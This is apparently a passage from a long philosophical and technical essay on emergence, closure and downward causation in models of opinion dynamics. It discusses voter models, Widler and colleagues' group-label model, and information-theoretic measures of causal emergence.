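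Suppose a manager has two assistants, who both adopt her opinion every evening. If exactly one of the three holds opinion 1 today, the number who hold it tomorrow will be 3 if that person is the manager and 0 if it is an assistant. Someone who recorded only the daily counts would think that chance was involved, although every step is determined. Butterfield calls this macro-indeterminism.

He doesn't find such failures mysterious. In the pilot-wave interpretation of quantum mechanics, for example, particles follow a deterministic law, but the quantum state, which leaves out their exact positions, evolves indeterministically and with the right probabilities. Many of the best-known equations of large-scale physics, including those for diffusion and fluid flow, do mesh with the behaviour of molecules, but they may do so only for a limited time, for all but a few micro states, or in the limit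 of infinitely many particles. Since descriptions of fluids need these qualifications, descriptions of voters surely will too.

We can also restore meshing by changing the cells. Merging the counts 0 and 3 in the office gives a variable that records whether everyone agrees and, if not, which opinion is ahead. This variable meshes because everyone always agrees by the next day, but it doesn't record which opinion they share. Splitting the cells according to whether the manager holds opinion 1 works better. Butterfield warns that merging can leave a variable with little information, and that splitting may have to continue because the new cells can break up in turn.

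Closure doesn't make a variable a property of the whole. The manager's opinion is closed on its own and predicts everything that matters in the office, but it belongs to one person.

### Four agents

In the voter model, a standard model of opinion dynamics, one agent at a time copies the opinion of another. Suppose there are four agents, two with opinion 1 and two with opinion 0, and any agent can copy any other. There are twelve equally likely choices of who copies whom. In four of them an agent with opinion 0 copies one with opinion 1, in four the reverse happens, and in four the two agents already agree. So the number of agents with opinion 1 rises, falls or stays at 2 with probability 1/3 each, and these probabilities are the same in all six possible arrangements of the opinions.

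Now suppose that agents 1 and 2 copy only each other, and so do agents 3 and 4. If the opinions are 11|00, both pairs agree and nothing will change. If they are 10|10, the agents in each pair disagree, so the total will move to 3 or 1 at the next step, with probability 1/2 each. The total is no longer closed, because it is 2 in both arrangements but the probabilities for its next value differ.

The total's history is now informative too. If the total is 2 twice in a row, we can be certain that the agents are frozen, which we could not infer from a single reading of 2.

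The number of 1s in each pair is closed. These two counts have nine possible combinations, compared with five possible totals and sixteen micro states. If both pairs start divided, all four agents end up at opinion 1 a quarter of the time and at opinion 0 a quarter of the time. In the remaining half, the pairs settle on different opinions and stay that way. If the copying rule stays the same but any agent can copy any other, the agents always reach a consensus eventually.

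### Two villages

Banisch and Lima show that the total in the voter model is closed if all pairs of agents are equally likely to interact, and they stress how restrictive this condition is. They then consider two villages of 50 people each, in which ties within a village are a hundred times as strong as ties between villages. In each of the following cases, half the population starts with each opinion:

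| Starting arrangement | Average number of steps to consensus |
|---|---|
| All hundred people mix equally | 6,880 |
| Two villages, each divided 25–25 | 9,437 |
| Two villages, each unanimous, with opposite opinions | 11,921 |

Consensus takes longest when the villages start out opposed because people then mostly meet neighbours who agree with them. Without any contact between the villages, the disagreement would be permanent. Counting within each village again gives a closed description. The two counts have 2,601 possible combinations, more than the 101 possible totals but far fewer than the $2^{100}$ micro states.

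Few networks simplify so well. If a hundred people stand in a ring and copy only their immediate neighbours, Banisch and Lima's method leaves at least $2^{100}/100$ macro states, or about $10^{28}$, so requiring closure barely reduces the number of states to track. Banisch and Lima expect the same difficulty wherever people's contacts vary a lot.

This matters for divided societies. If a poll puts support for a policy at 50%, people of all kinds may be arguing with one another, or two religious communities may each have settled on their own answer. To forecast how opinion will change, a pollster needs the level of support in each community and some idea of how much the communities mix. Divisions can also come from the opinions themselves. *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models*, also from 2012, finds that different opinions can coexist permanently under bounded confidence, where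 people ignore anyone whose views are too far from their own.

Yet the total is enough to predict how likely each opinion is to win in the villages, though not how long agreement will take. When two people who disagree meet, either is equally likely to copy the other, so the total is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one, and its expected value never changes. Since the villages eventually agree, the probability that opinion 1 wins equals its starting share, which is 1/2 in all three rows of the table.

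### Ambiguous manipulations

An experimenter setting the total to 2 in the paired population has to choose between arrangements like 11|00 and 10|10, and that choice affects what happens next. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation. Woodward's requirement of realisation independence rules out such manipulations.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total cholesterol, which includes harmful and protective kinds. According to the paper, researchers once assigned patients to diets to find out how total cholesterol affected heart disease. Some found that raising the total increased the disease, and others found that it reduced it. Both could have been right about their own diets, because a diet can raise the total by raising either kind.

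We can remove the ambiguity by saying more about the intervention. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) argues that a claim about an aggregate's effect needs an explicit account of how intervening on the aggregate changes its components. If a diet always raised the harmful kind by three units for every unit of the protective kind, the total would have a definite effect under that diet. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) treats this as a matter of degree. The error from using the total depends on which diets we allow, and is smaller if they all have similar effects on the two kinds.

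Even the direction of causation between two aggregates can be ambiguous. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an abstract example, which we can picture as two families. In one, a mother influences her son's opinion, and in the other, a daughter influences her father's. A campaign that raises the parents' average by persuading the mother also changes the children's average, but one that persuades the father does not. Persuading the daughter changes both averages. It therefore makes little sense to ask which average causes the other without saying whom the campaign will persuade.

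### When a macro model is faithful

Rubenstein and colleagues give a general test for whether a macro model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the individuals. Let $\tau$ be the coarse-graining, and let $\omega$ translate each intervention on individuals into an intervention on the aggregates. The macro model is an exact transformation of the micro model if

$$\tau\big(P_{\text{micro}}^{\,do(i)}\big) = P_{\text{macro}}^{\,do(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

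where each $P$ is the distribution of outcomes after the intervention. On the left, we change some individuals, find out what happens to everyone and then compute the aggregates. On the right, we change the aggregates and use only the macro model. Both routes must give the same result. The test also requires that if we can add one intervention to another at the micro level, we can do so at the macro level.

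One of their results shows when averages pass. Suppose that $n$ commentators influence $m$ voters, and that each voter's opinion is a weighted sum of the commentators' opinions plus something of the voter's own. If every commentator has the same influence $a$ when we add it up over all the voters, then

$$\text{voters' average} = \frac{a\,n}{m} \times \text{commentators' average} + \text{the average of the voters' own contributions}$$

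If one commentator has twice the total influence of another, the same change in her opinion moves the voters' average twice as far, so "raising the commentators' average" is ambiguous. Which voters each commentator reaches doesn't matter.

The result of the test depends on which interventions we allow. If an experimenter always gives both agents in each pair the same opinion, the total for the four agents stays where she sets it, at 0, 2 or 4. A macro model containing only the total would then predict her results perfectly, but it would fail as soon as she gave the two agents in a pair different opinions.

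Beckers and Halpern (2018) object in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformations are too easy to find. Two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other if neither allows any interventions and each has only one possible starting condition. Beckers and Halpern therefore propose stricter definitions, in which the coarse-graining determines which micro interventions correspond to which macro interventions. One of these, strong abstraction, also requires every possible intervention on the macro variables to have a counterpart at the micro level.

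Their main example is an election with 99 voters in three blocs of 33, such as older wealthy voters or young single people. A campaign can run one or both of two advertisements, and members of the same bloc are equally likely to respond to them. The macro model includes only the number of votes in each bloc and the winner, and it correctly predicts the advertisements' effects. But it can't represent an intervention that changes only voter 3's vote, because setting one vote doesn't determine her bloc's total. A campaign manager can use this model to decide which advertisements to run, but someone planning to bribe voter 3 needs a more detailed one.

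### Society as software

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare closed macro variables to software. A program that adds two numbers gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing. They define three ways in which a macro process can be self-contained:

- Informational closure: the micro state's history is no better at predicting the macro variable's future than the macro variable's own history is.
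- Causal closure: every difference between micro histories that matters to the macro variable's future is also visible at the macro level.
- Computational closure: the simplest machine that predicts the macro process is a coarse-graining of the simplest machine that predicts the micro process. Each machine's states group together histories that lead to the same forecast.

Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent, and both imply computational closure for variables computed from the present micro state. Computational closure doesn't imply the other two. It can depend on the system starting in a particular distribution of states, so a disturbance may destroy it.

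Closure can save a great deal of computation. In some models of refugee movements, the number of people in each camp at the next step depends only on the current numbers in every location. A relief agency deciding how many tents to send can simulate those numbers without following each refugee, so the computing time depends mainly on the number of locations.

Rosas and colleagues say that a causally closed process can fairly be described as causing its own future. But closure guarantees what would happen under interventions only if the micro description includes everything relevant. Closure can also be trivial. If the weather were pure noise, with each day unrelated to the last, it would be informationally closed, because knowing more about today could not improve a forecast for tomorrow.

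Another of their examples shows that closure isn't enough for downward causation. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two chambers, each step picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with a fixed probability. The number of molecules in each chamber is closed, but no molecule responds to that number or to any other molecule. If voters changed sides in the same way, we could predict the majority's future size from its current size, even though that size didn't influence any voter.

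Rosas has since proposed a reason why some groupings are closed and most aren't. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025), he proves that if certain rearrangements of a system leave its transition probabilities unchanged, then grouping the states they turn into one another gives a closed variable. When any of the four agents can copy any other, every rearrangement of the agents qualifies, including those that turn 11|00 into 10|10. When they copy only within pairs, we can swap partners or swap the two pairs, but neither turns 11|00 into 10|10. Grouping states that differ only by swapped partners gives the nine macro states above. If we also group states that differ by swapped pairs, we get six macro states, which are closed too.

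He tested the idea on simulated networks of 400 artificial neurons, trained to recall the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Groupings based on these symmetries predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did. Real societies have few exact symmetries, so approximate closure is probably more useful for them. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) includes both strict and approximate closure in a framework meant to unify several theories of emergence.

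### The system, the questioner or the agents

Whether a variable is closed is a fact about the system. The paired agents are frozen at 11|00 regardless of what we want to know about them. But closure leaves many candidates, since the full micro state is always closed, and so is a useless variable that has the same value in every state. Rubenstein and colleagues offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations and write that there is "no such thing as a 'correct' model".

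The choice must therefore depend partly on the question. In the two villages, the total is the right variable for predicting which opinion will probably win, while the count in each village is the right one for predicting how long that will take. Beckers and Halpern say that judging which differences are inessential is to some extent "in the eye of the beholder". Woodward likewise thinks that talk of levels sometimes reflects real independence in nature and sometimes the limits of what people can calculate or measure. One way to reduce the role of judgement is to choose the coarse-graining that scores highest on a measure of causal strength. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys this approach.

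None of this makes the choice arbitrary. Preferring the total doesn't make it sufficient for predicting how long the villages will disagree. Rosas also finds that an observer whose measurements share a system's symmetries can update her beliefs about a closed variable without tracking the details beneath it. The way a system works therefore makes some questions easier to answer.

For downward causation, what the agents track matters more than closure. Suppose the villagers mostly copy their neighbours but sometimes adopt whichever opinion is ahead in a national poll. The national share then influences people in both villages. It is a good variable for explaining why a villager changed her mind, even though nobody can forecast the share properly without the figures for each village.

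What the agents track is a fact about the system, and it can change. Suppose a newspaper starts to print the share of opinion 1 among the even-numbered agents, and each of the hundred agents adopts whichever opinion is ahead in that figure, or keeps its own if there is a tie. The even-numbered share, which was arbitrary before, is now closed, meaning that its current value determines its next one. The total is no longer closed. If 60 agents hold opinion 1, the total will rise if they include 30 of the 50 even-numbered agents, but fall if they include 20.

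## An opinion model in which the majority is said to pull the agents

The newspaper in the last example influenced the agents because they read it. In Widler and colleagues' model, the agents have only a tally of what others have told them, yet Widler and colleagues conclude that the overall distribution of opinions acted on the agents. Since the model's rules are fully known, we can check how the distribution could have affected them.

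### Visible choices and hidden strengths

The agents are a version of those in the CODA model (short for Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions), which André Martins, one of Widler's co-authors, had proposed earlier. Martins (2007), in *Continuous Opinions and Discrete Actions in Opinion Dynamics Problems*, separates what people choose from how sure they are. Each agent assigns a probability $p$ to the claim that option A is better than option B, and it chooses whichever option it thinks is more likely to be better. Other agents see only the choice. An agent that sees someone choose A treats this as evidence for A and updates by Bayes' rule, which adds a constant to its log-odds:

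$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \ell \to \ell + \nu, \qquad \nu = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how likely the agent thinks it is that another person picks the better option. Seeing someone choose B subtracts $\nu$ instead. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, then $\nu$ is about 0.85. An agent with $p = 0.6$ has log-odds of about 0.41, so one observation of B changes its choice. But if it then sees A chosen a hundred times in a row, it needs about a hundred observations of B to change its choice again.

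Martins placed 2,500 agents on a grid, where each could observe only its four neighbours. At the start, a single observation could change any agent's choice. After each agent had updated about 800 times, many were about 800 observations away from switching, and the grid had split into lasting regions with opposite choices. The local majority held each region in place. *Opinion dynamics* (2016), a review, reports that a later version, in which agents could change their position in the network, produced less extremism and ended with a single cluster.

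Widler and colleagues also use 2,500 agents, but any agent can meet any other, and an issue can have up to ten choices. Each agent has a strength for each choice, which starts at a random value between 0 and 3, and it expresses its strongest choice. At every step, each agent hears the choice of one randomly chosen agent and normally adds 1 to its own strength for that choice.

Agents also belong to groups, which the paper calls labels. In the reported runs, a message from a member of the same group adds 20. A single meeting can cover up to 20 issues. In some runs, agents ignore members of other groups. At each step an agent may drop its label, with a small probability that the researchers vary. An agent without a label adopts one with probability 0.1 per step, so it rejoins a group after about ten steps on average. It keeps the strengths it has built up.

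### Three routes to agreement, or to none

How often agents drop their labels largely determines what happens:

- If they never do, and they ignore other groups, each group agrees internally within about 500 steps and then stays as it is. Different groups can hold different choices for ever. The paper calls this the independent regime.
- If the probability is high enough (roughly 0.001 or more), the groups become similar to one another by about step 500, before their own members agree. Everyone agrees by step 1,000 to 2,000. This is the parallel regime.
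- At lower probabilities above zero, each group first agrees internally, often on a different choice from the others. The groups then become divided again, and only later does everyone agree. In the runs with a probability of 0.001, this iterative regime took about 10,000 steps.

The boundary between the last two regimes depends on the other settings, so a probability of 0.001 can lead to either. The researchers ran ten simulations for each combination of settings, but their causal analysis follows just one run in the iterative regime.

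That run has 8 groups, one issue with 5 choices, and a 0.0001 probability of dropping a label. Agents ignore members of other groups. By step 50, two of the five choices had almost disappeared from group 1, and by step 200 the group was settling on choice 4. Other groups had settled on other choices. Choice 4 was the most popular overall, but it may not have had a majority. The paper says only two of the eight groups favoured it, which would be about a quarter of the agents, although its next sentence seems to count four groups. By about step 22,400 the groups shared a preference for choice 4 but were divided internally, and by about step 55,000 every agent preferred it.

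During this time, agents' minds became much harder to change. The paper measures this with an activation barrier, the amount of contrary evidence an agent would need before it switched. In group 1 the barrier rose from about 2 at the start to about 500 at step 50 and 10,000 at step 200. The last figure makes sense if one meeting within a group can add 400, from 20 messages worth 20 each. With eight groups of similar size, an agent meets a member of its own group about once every eight steps, or 25 times in 200 steps, which would add 10,000.

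Widler and colleagues argue that this barrier produces both time-scale separation and downward causation. As it rises, agents switch less often, so the distribution of choices in their group becomes stable. An agent must then hear many messages before it can switch, which gives it a large sample from a distribution that is hardly changing. Larger samples reflect the group more accurately, so the agents' tallies come to favour the same choice. According to the paper, the same thing happens one level up. Once the groups have settled, the distribution across the whole population barely changes, and it pulls the groups towards the same choice.

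### How a majority can pull an agent that never sees it

A simpler case shows that the sampling part of this argument is sound. Suppose there are two choices, every message adds 1, and 55% of the population always favours choice 1. Each message an agent hears is for choice 1 with probability 0.55 and for choice 0 with probability 0.45. On average, ten messages move the agent one step towards choice 1.

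An agent that is 11 messages committed to choice 0 therefore takes

$$\frac{11}{0.55 - 0.45} = 110 \text{ messages}$$

on average to reach the point of switching. The time varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 104 messages, but the agent is certain to get there eventually. An agent that is 11 messages committed to choice 1 may never get there. The problem has the same form as that of a gambler who makes repeated bets at favourable odds, and the formula in lecture notes from Columbia University gives the probability that she ever loses her whole stake. For the agent, it is

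$$\left(\frac{0.45}{0.55}\right)^{11} \approx 0.11$$

Stronger commitment makes the first agent slower to switch and the second much less likely to:

| Messages committed | Average wait if committed to the minority choice | Chance of ever reaching a tie if committed to the majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 messages | 82% |
| 11 | 110 messages | 11% |
| 100 | 1,000 messages | about 2 in a billion |

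A high barrier therefore mainly protects an agent from an unlucky run of meetings, not from the majority. In the voter model, where agents have no memory, an agent in this population would keep switching back and forth and hold the minority choice 45% of the time.

With five choices, the most popular one can pull agents in the same way even without a majority. If 25% of the population favours choice 4 and 20% favours an agent's current choice, about 56% of the messages that affect the contest between the two are for choice 4.

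This requires only that the share stay the same while the agent samples it. The agent doesn't need to know the share, and the messages don't need to come from a population. A machine that played recorded messages, 55% of them for choice 1, would have the same effect.

But a share that starts at 55% may not stay there. Suppose the supporters of choice 1 are each only one message committed, while those of choice 0 are each 100 messages committed. After everyone has heard one more message, 45% of choice 1's supporters are tied and choose at random, so support for choice 1 falls to about 43%. Most messages now favour choice 0, and its supporters won't change their minds for a long time, so the original majority loses. Widler and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the barrier rises evenly, which is reasonable in their model because all agents hear messages at about the same rate. Among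 real voters, a large but weakly committed majority might well lose to a strongly committed minority.

### Changing minds or changing groups

Between steps 200 and 22,400, the groups in the example run came to share a preference for choice 4. Widler and colleagues attribute this to global downward causation and say that the stable distribution "compels" the groups to align. They also explain that stubborn agents carried their opinions into new groups when they moved. This movement could have aligned the groups without any agent changing its opinion.

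With a probability of 0.0001 per step, an agent drops its label on average 2.2 times in 22,200 steps, and about 89% of agents drop it at least once. If they choose new groups at random, each group gradually becomes a cross-section of the population. Suppose that a group unanimously favours choice 2 at step 200 and that no agent changes its preference after that. By step 22,400, only about 11% of the group's members have been there throughout, and the rest reflect the population. If choice 4 leads choice 2 by more than about 12 percentage points in the population, the group will now favour choice 4, even though none of its members has changed preference.

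Some persuasion probably happened as well, since a newcomer to a unanimous group adopts the group's opinion after about as long as it spent building up its old one, unless it moves again first. But the paper reports that the overall distribution changed only marginally during this phase, as we would expect if agents were mainly changing places. If many agents had been switching to the overall majority's opinion, the majority's share should have grown, unless others were switching away from it at a similar rate.

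The last phase is different, because movement alone can't produce consensus. By then, migration has brought agents with different opinions into every group, so each group resembles the population, and an agent that listens only to its own group is in effect sampling everybody. Choice 4 is the most common in these samples, and agents who prefer something else gradually switch to it. In this phase, the most popular choice in the population does pull individuals, in the sense of the sampling calculation.

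### How strong the evidence is

Widler and colleagues say that all of Flack's criteria for the strong form of downward causation can be observed while the groups first settle. Their case is reasonable for some of the criteria. The leading choice in group 1 at step 50 predicts what its members will choose at step 200. Each agent's tally is also a sample of the opinions in its group, so the agents plausibly tune to an estimate of their group's majority.

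The case is much weaker for the whole population. In the worked run, agents ignore members of other groups, and only two or three of the 2,500 agents have no label at any time, so almost everything an agent hears comes from its own group. The paper describes the tally as an estimate of the distribution in the agent's local community. Until the groups have mixed, hardly any agent is estimating the overall majority, although Flack requires nearly all of them to do so.

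Flack also requires an aggregate to withstand small disturbances. Widler and colleagues report that the distributions became stable, but they don't report disturbing one to see whether it recovered. Their evidence for time-scale separation in the first phase is that agents changed their preferred choice much less often after about ten steps. But the group's distribution slows down because its members' choices do, so this doesn't show that the distribution came to change more slowly than those choices. It did come to change more slowly than the hidden strengths, which kept changing with every message.

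As with the two towns, two speeds can arise just from who influences whom. *Mesoscopic analytical approach in a three state opinion model* (2022) finds a fast phase and a slow phase in a similar model, and traces the fast phase to meetings between agents who agree and the slow phase to meetings between agents who don't.

The paper reports that mutual information between the levels increased, but it gives no values. It describes calculating two measures, an index of diversity within groups and an index of similarity between them. Whether mutual information increased also depends on which quantities one compares. Mutual information between an agent's group and its choice, for example, falls when the groups come to agree. If everyone in one group favours A and everyone in an equally large second group favours B, we can infer an agent's choice from its group, and the mutual information is 1 bit.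 If the second group then switches to A, everyone makes the same choice and the mutual information falls to zero. An increase might appear in a comparison of many runs with different winners, but the causal analysis uses only one run.

Even a calculated value would not have shown causation. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) explains that causal versions of the measure compare interventions with their effects. Widler and colleagues intervened on how often agents change groups, and their results are good evidence that this affects whether and how fast a population agrees. But they never changed the majority separately from the meetings through which agents learn about it.

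### Separating the majority from the messages

In their review of agent-based modelling, *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) complain that the field tends to emphasise simulation over experimentation. They recommend counterfactual experiments, in which researchers change one input and compare the resulting histories. This would be easy with the Widler model, because a programmer can save a run at any step and restart it with one thing changed.

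To separate the majority from the messages, the programmer could pick 100 agents as listeners, whom nobody else hears. She would fix the choices of the other 2,400 so that either 55% or 45% of them favour choice 1. Independently, she would replace the messages that reach the listeners with a stream in which either 55% or 45% favour choice 1. We know from the rules that the listeners will follow the messages in all four combinations, even when the majority favours the other choice. So the majority has no effect that bypasses the agents' contacts.

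She could then let the listeners meet the others at random again. If she raised support for choice 1 among the 2,400 from 45% to 55%, more of the listeners would end up with choice 1. The majority would therefore affect the listeners, entirely through contacts. But the listeners are not among the 2,400, so this would not yet be a case of a whole acting on its own parts.

Some other models let the majority influence agents separately from their neighbours. In *Phase change in an opinion-dynamics model with separation of time scales*, Iñiguez, Kertész and colleagues (2010) place agents on a ring, where each responds to its close neighbours and also, positively or negatively, to the overall mood of everyone else. A programmer could change the mood reported to an agent without changing the neighbours' opinions, whereas the Widler model has no such report to change.

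A second experiment would keep overall support for choice 1 at 55% and change only who holds which opinion. In one version, 55% of every group would favour choice 1. In the other, 90% would favour it in four groups and 20% in the remaining four. An agent that ignores outsiders and belongs to one of the 20% groups will move towards choice 0, although choice 1 has the same overall majority in both versions. The experiment could also vary how committed the supporters are. A third experiment would restart the worked run at step 200 and let agents change groups but not opinions. If the groups became aligned about as quickly as before, the middle phase would not need any influence from the majority.

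### What the four views make of the model

Reductionists can accept everything that happens in the model, because meetings and memories produce every switch. The sampling calculation also supports them, since a machine could send the same messages and have the same effect. But a list of the meetings would not show that most agents would have made the same choice if they had met different people, which the majority explains.

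This gives interventionists good reason to count the majority as a cause in the last phase. The groups are well mixed by then, so who holds which opinion should matter little, as long as supporters of the different choices are about equally committed. In the middle phase, who holds which opinion matters a lot, so the overall share alone is a poor candidate for a cause of what an agent does next.

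The model gives little support to the constraint-based view. The rising barrier limits what agents can easily do, but it consists of strengths stored in each agent. The rule that stops agents from listening to other groups is a stricter limit, but the programmers imposed it. Flack's tuning-based view fits the model best, as long as the aggregate is the group's majority. It fits the overall majority only after migration has made each group a fair sample of the population.

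Widler and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions need empirical validation and a more rigorous mathematical analysis. The model is a closed system in which each agent has at most one group identity, and it leaves out the media and political institutions. These omissions matter because the model reaches consensus whenever agents change groups at all, while many democracies remain divided despite plenty of contact between groups. They suggest that real communities may not all tune to the same distribution, for example because they trust different news sources. That is plausible, but the simulations don't test it. Widler is a member of MATH+'s *Modeling Democratic Discourse*, a follow-up project at the Free University of Berlin that runs throughout 2026. Its aims are to measure causal influence across scales and to connect the model to empirical data.

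## Whether downward causation can be measured

Several groups of researchers have tried to turn emergence or downward causation into a number that anyone could calculate from a model or a set of data. Most of their measures use mutual information. Suppose we want to guess agent 17's next opinion, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. Our uncertainty is then 1 bit, the amount that the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. If learning which opinion is ahead makes us 90% sure of the answer, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so we have gained 0.53 bits of information about agent 17. In general,

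$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty left once we know $X$. Mutual information is symmetrical, so $X$ tells us exactly as much about $Y$ as $Y$ does about $X$. It therefore can't show by itself which of the two causes the other, or whether either does.

### Effective information

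In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, combined mutual information with interventions. An experimenter sets a system to each of its $n$ possible states equally often and sees what state comes next. The mutual information between the two is the effective information. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$, then

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\,\log_2 \frac{p_{ij}}{\bar p_j}, \qquad \bar p_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k p_{kj}$$

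Hoel and colleagues calculate effective information for a system's micro states and again for a coarse-graining, which groups those states into fewer macro states. They use the term causal emergence for cases where the coarse-graining scores higher.

Imagine three workers deciding whether to strike, each either for or against, which gives eight possible arrangements of their opinions. If all three are in favour, they stay in favour. Otherwise, they move at random to any of the seven arrangements that aren't unanimously in favour. The effective information of this full description is only 0.54 bits, because the next arrangement is usually unpredictable. Now suppose we record only whether the workers are unanimously in favour. The effective information rises to 1 bit, because whichever answer holds now will also hold next. Hoel (2016) explains such gains by analogy with engineering, where a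 good code makes messages more reliable on a noisy line.

### Where the gain comes from

The gain in this example depends entirely on how often the experimenter makes the workers unanimous. They are unanimous one time in eight when she chooses among eight arrangements, and half the time when she chooses between two macro values. If she made them unanimous one time in eight in both cases, the macro description would score 0.54 bits, the same as the micro description.

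Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reconciling emergences* that a summary of any system never carries more information about the system's future than the full state does, as long as both calculations use the same distribution of states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew attention to the mismatch between the two sets of interventions in a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*.

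Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, show that the method can also group together states that behave differently. We can see this by changing one detail of the strike. If workers 1 and 2 are in favour and worker 3 is not, there is a 50% chance that all three will be in favour at the next step. Otherwise they move at random among the seven arrangements, as before. The macro description still scores higher than the full one (0.81 bits against 0.57), but "not unanimous" now covers six arrangements that can't lead to unanimity in one step and one that does so half the time.

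Breaking up a unanimous group is therefore an ambiguous manipulation. Hoel's method averages over the seven arrangements to get a single probability of returning to unanimity, one in fourteen. Eberhardt and Lee object that this averaging is arbitrary and that the macro dynamics may not match the micro dynamics over several steps. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) works through one of their examples and likewise calls the grouping with the most effective information unreasonable.

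Hoel can answer the complaint about mixed groupings by restricting which groupings count. His later version allows only macro descriptions that pass a strict test of closure, which would exclude the altered strike example and keep the original. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* similarly requires a macro state to be an accurate enough stand-in for the micro states it summarises.

The choice of interventions is harder to settle. According to *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), every measure of causation needs some distribution of interventions, and using the natural frequencies would lose the advantage of intervening. Hoel adds that scientists must be able to intervene on a macro variable without consulting its micro states. Otherwise, anyone who tested a light switch would have to weight its positions by the atoms involved. One of the referees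 of Eberhardt and Lee's paper thought that Hoel's choice was legitimate for studying what a mechanism can do, but not what a system actually does. This distinction seems right. For a real electorate, we usually want to know about majorities that occur, so giving every possible arrangement equal weight could be very misleading.

### What the 2025 revision changes

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, starts from two simpler ideas, sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes its effect certain, and necessary to the extent that the effect would not happen without it. One version of his new score combines how predictable effects are with how much they differ between causes. It equals the information from cause to effect divided by $\log_2 n$, the maximum for a system with $n$ states.

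The division can change the result. Suppose worker 1 never changes her mind, while workers 2 and 3 set their opinions by coin toss at every step. Recording all three opinions gives 1 bit of effective information, and so does recording only worker 1's, so the 2013 theory finds no gain. But the new score rises from 1/3 to 1. One of Hoel's examples has the same structure, with eight states in two blocks of four. In the version with workers, the higher-scoring macro description is just one person's opinion, so a gain isn't evidence that the group as a whole is doing anything.

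The new score also depends less on the choice of interventions. It still rises, from 0.18 to 0.54, if the original three strikers are unanimous one time in eight under both descriptions. But the information is 0.54 bits in each case, and the score rises only because the maximum falls from 3 bits to 1. The macro description has the advantage of leaving out a lot of noise, but it contains no additional influence.

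Hoel's revision also drops the search for a single best scale. He follows a path of successively coarser descriptions and credits each step with what it adds to the score. A system has high "emergent complexity" if the gains are spread over many steps. In the 2013 theory, a successful macro description seemed to exclude the micro one as a cause. Hoel now considers this reversal of Kim's argument counterintuitive, and in the new theory both scales can contribute. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends the analysis from one path to a system's full structure of scales.

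Both versions compare descriptions of a whole system, so neither measures the influence of a whole on one of its parts. Dewhurst's *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020) questions whether Hoel's measure is genuinely causal or emergent. In Yuan and colleagues' summary of the objection, the measure supports a kind of causal explanation but not new causal powers.

### Predicting a part from the whole

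Rosas and colleagues define downward causation directly, starting from partial information decomposition, a method that divides the information several sources provide about a target into three components. Information is redundant if more than one source provides it, unique if only one does, and synergistic if the sources provide it only in combination. For example, when two switches control the same hallway light, the position of one switch doesn't show whether the light is on, but the positions of both do.

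Let $V$ be a macro feature of a system, such as which opinion is ahead. By their definition, $V$ exerts downward causation if it provides unique information about what some part will do next, meaning information that no part provides on its own. Stricter versions compare $V$ with pairs or larger groups of parts.

Rosas and colleagues' minimal example uses parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Suppose everyone's present opinion is a coin toss and agent 1's next opinion depends only on the group's parity. The parity then predicts agent 1's next opinion perfectly, though no single opinion helps predict it. If the parity instead predicts the group's next parity but nothing about any individual, they call this causal decoupling.

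They also require that $V$ add nothing to our predictions once we know the complete micro state. The parts together therefore provide all the information in $V$, even though no part alone does, so downward causation in their sense can't conflict with the exclusion argument.

The full decomposition is hard to calculate for large systems, so they give three simpler quantities. With primes for the later time,

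$$\Psi = I(V;V') - \sum_i I(x_i;V')$$

$$\Delta = \max_j\Big[I(V;x_j') - \sum_i I(x_i;x_j')\Big], \qquad \Gamma = \max_j I(V;x_j')$$

$\Psi$ compares how well the feature predicts its own future with how well the parts, taken one at a time, predict that future. $\Delta$ makes the same comparison for the future of a single part, and $\Gamma$ is the most information the feature gives about any one part. A positive $\Psi$ is enough for causal emergence, and a positive $\Delta$ is enough for downward causation. A positive $\Psi$ with a $\Gamma$ of zero indicates decoupling. Negative values of $\Psi$ or $\Delta$ are inconclusive.

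Rosas and colleagues tried these tests on a simulated flock of ten birds. Each bird heads for the centre of the flock, keeps away from its nearest neighbour and aligns its direction with the birds around it. The macro feature was the position of the flock's centre. $\Psi$ was positive when the birds avoided one another moderately. With strong avoidance, the flock broke up and its centre became hard to predict. With no avoidance, the birds circled a slowly moving centre, and each bird provided so much information about it that the sum in the formula was too large for $\Psi$ to be positive.

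They also used recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque that was reaching for things. The macro feature was a program's estimate of the monkey's wrist position, based on these signals. Over 8 milliseconds, $\Psi$ was 1.275 and $\Gamma$ was 0.049. For moving patterns in the Game of Life, $\Psi$ was 0.58 and $\Gamma$ was 0.009.

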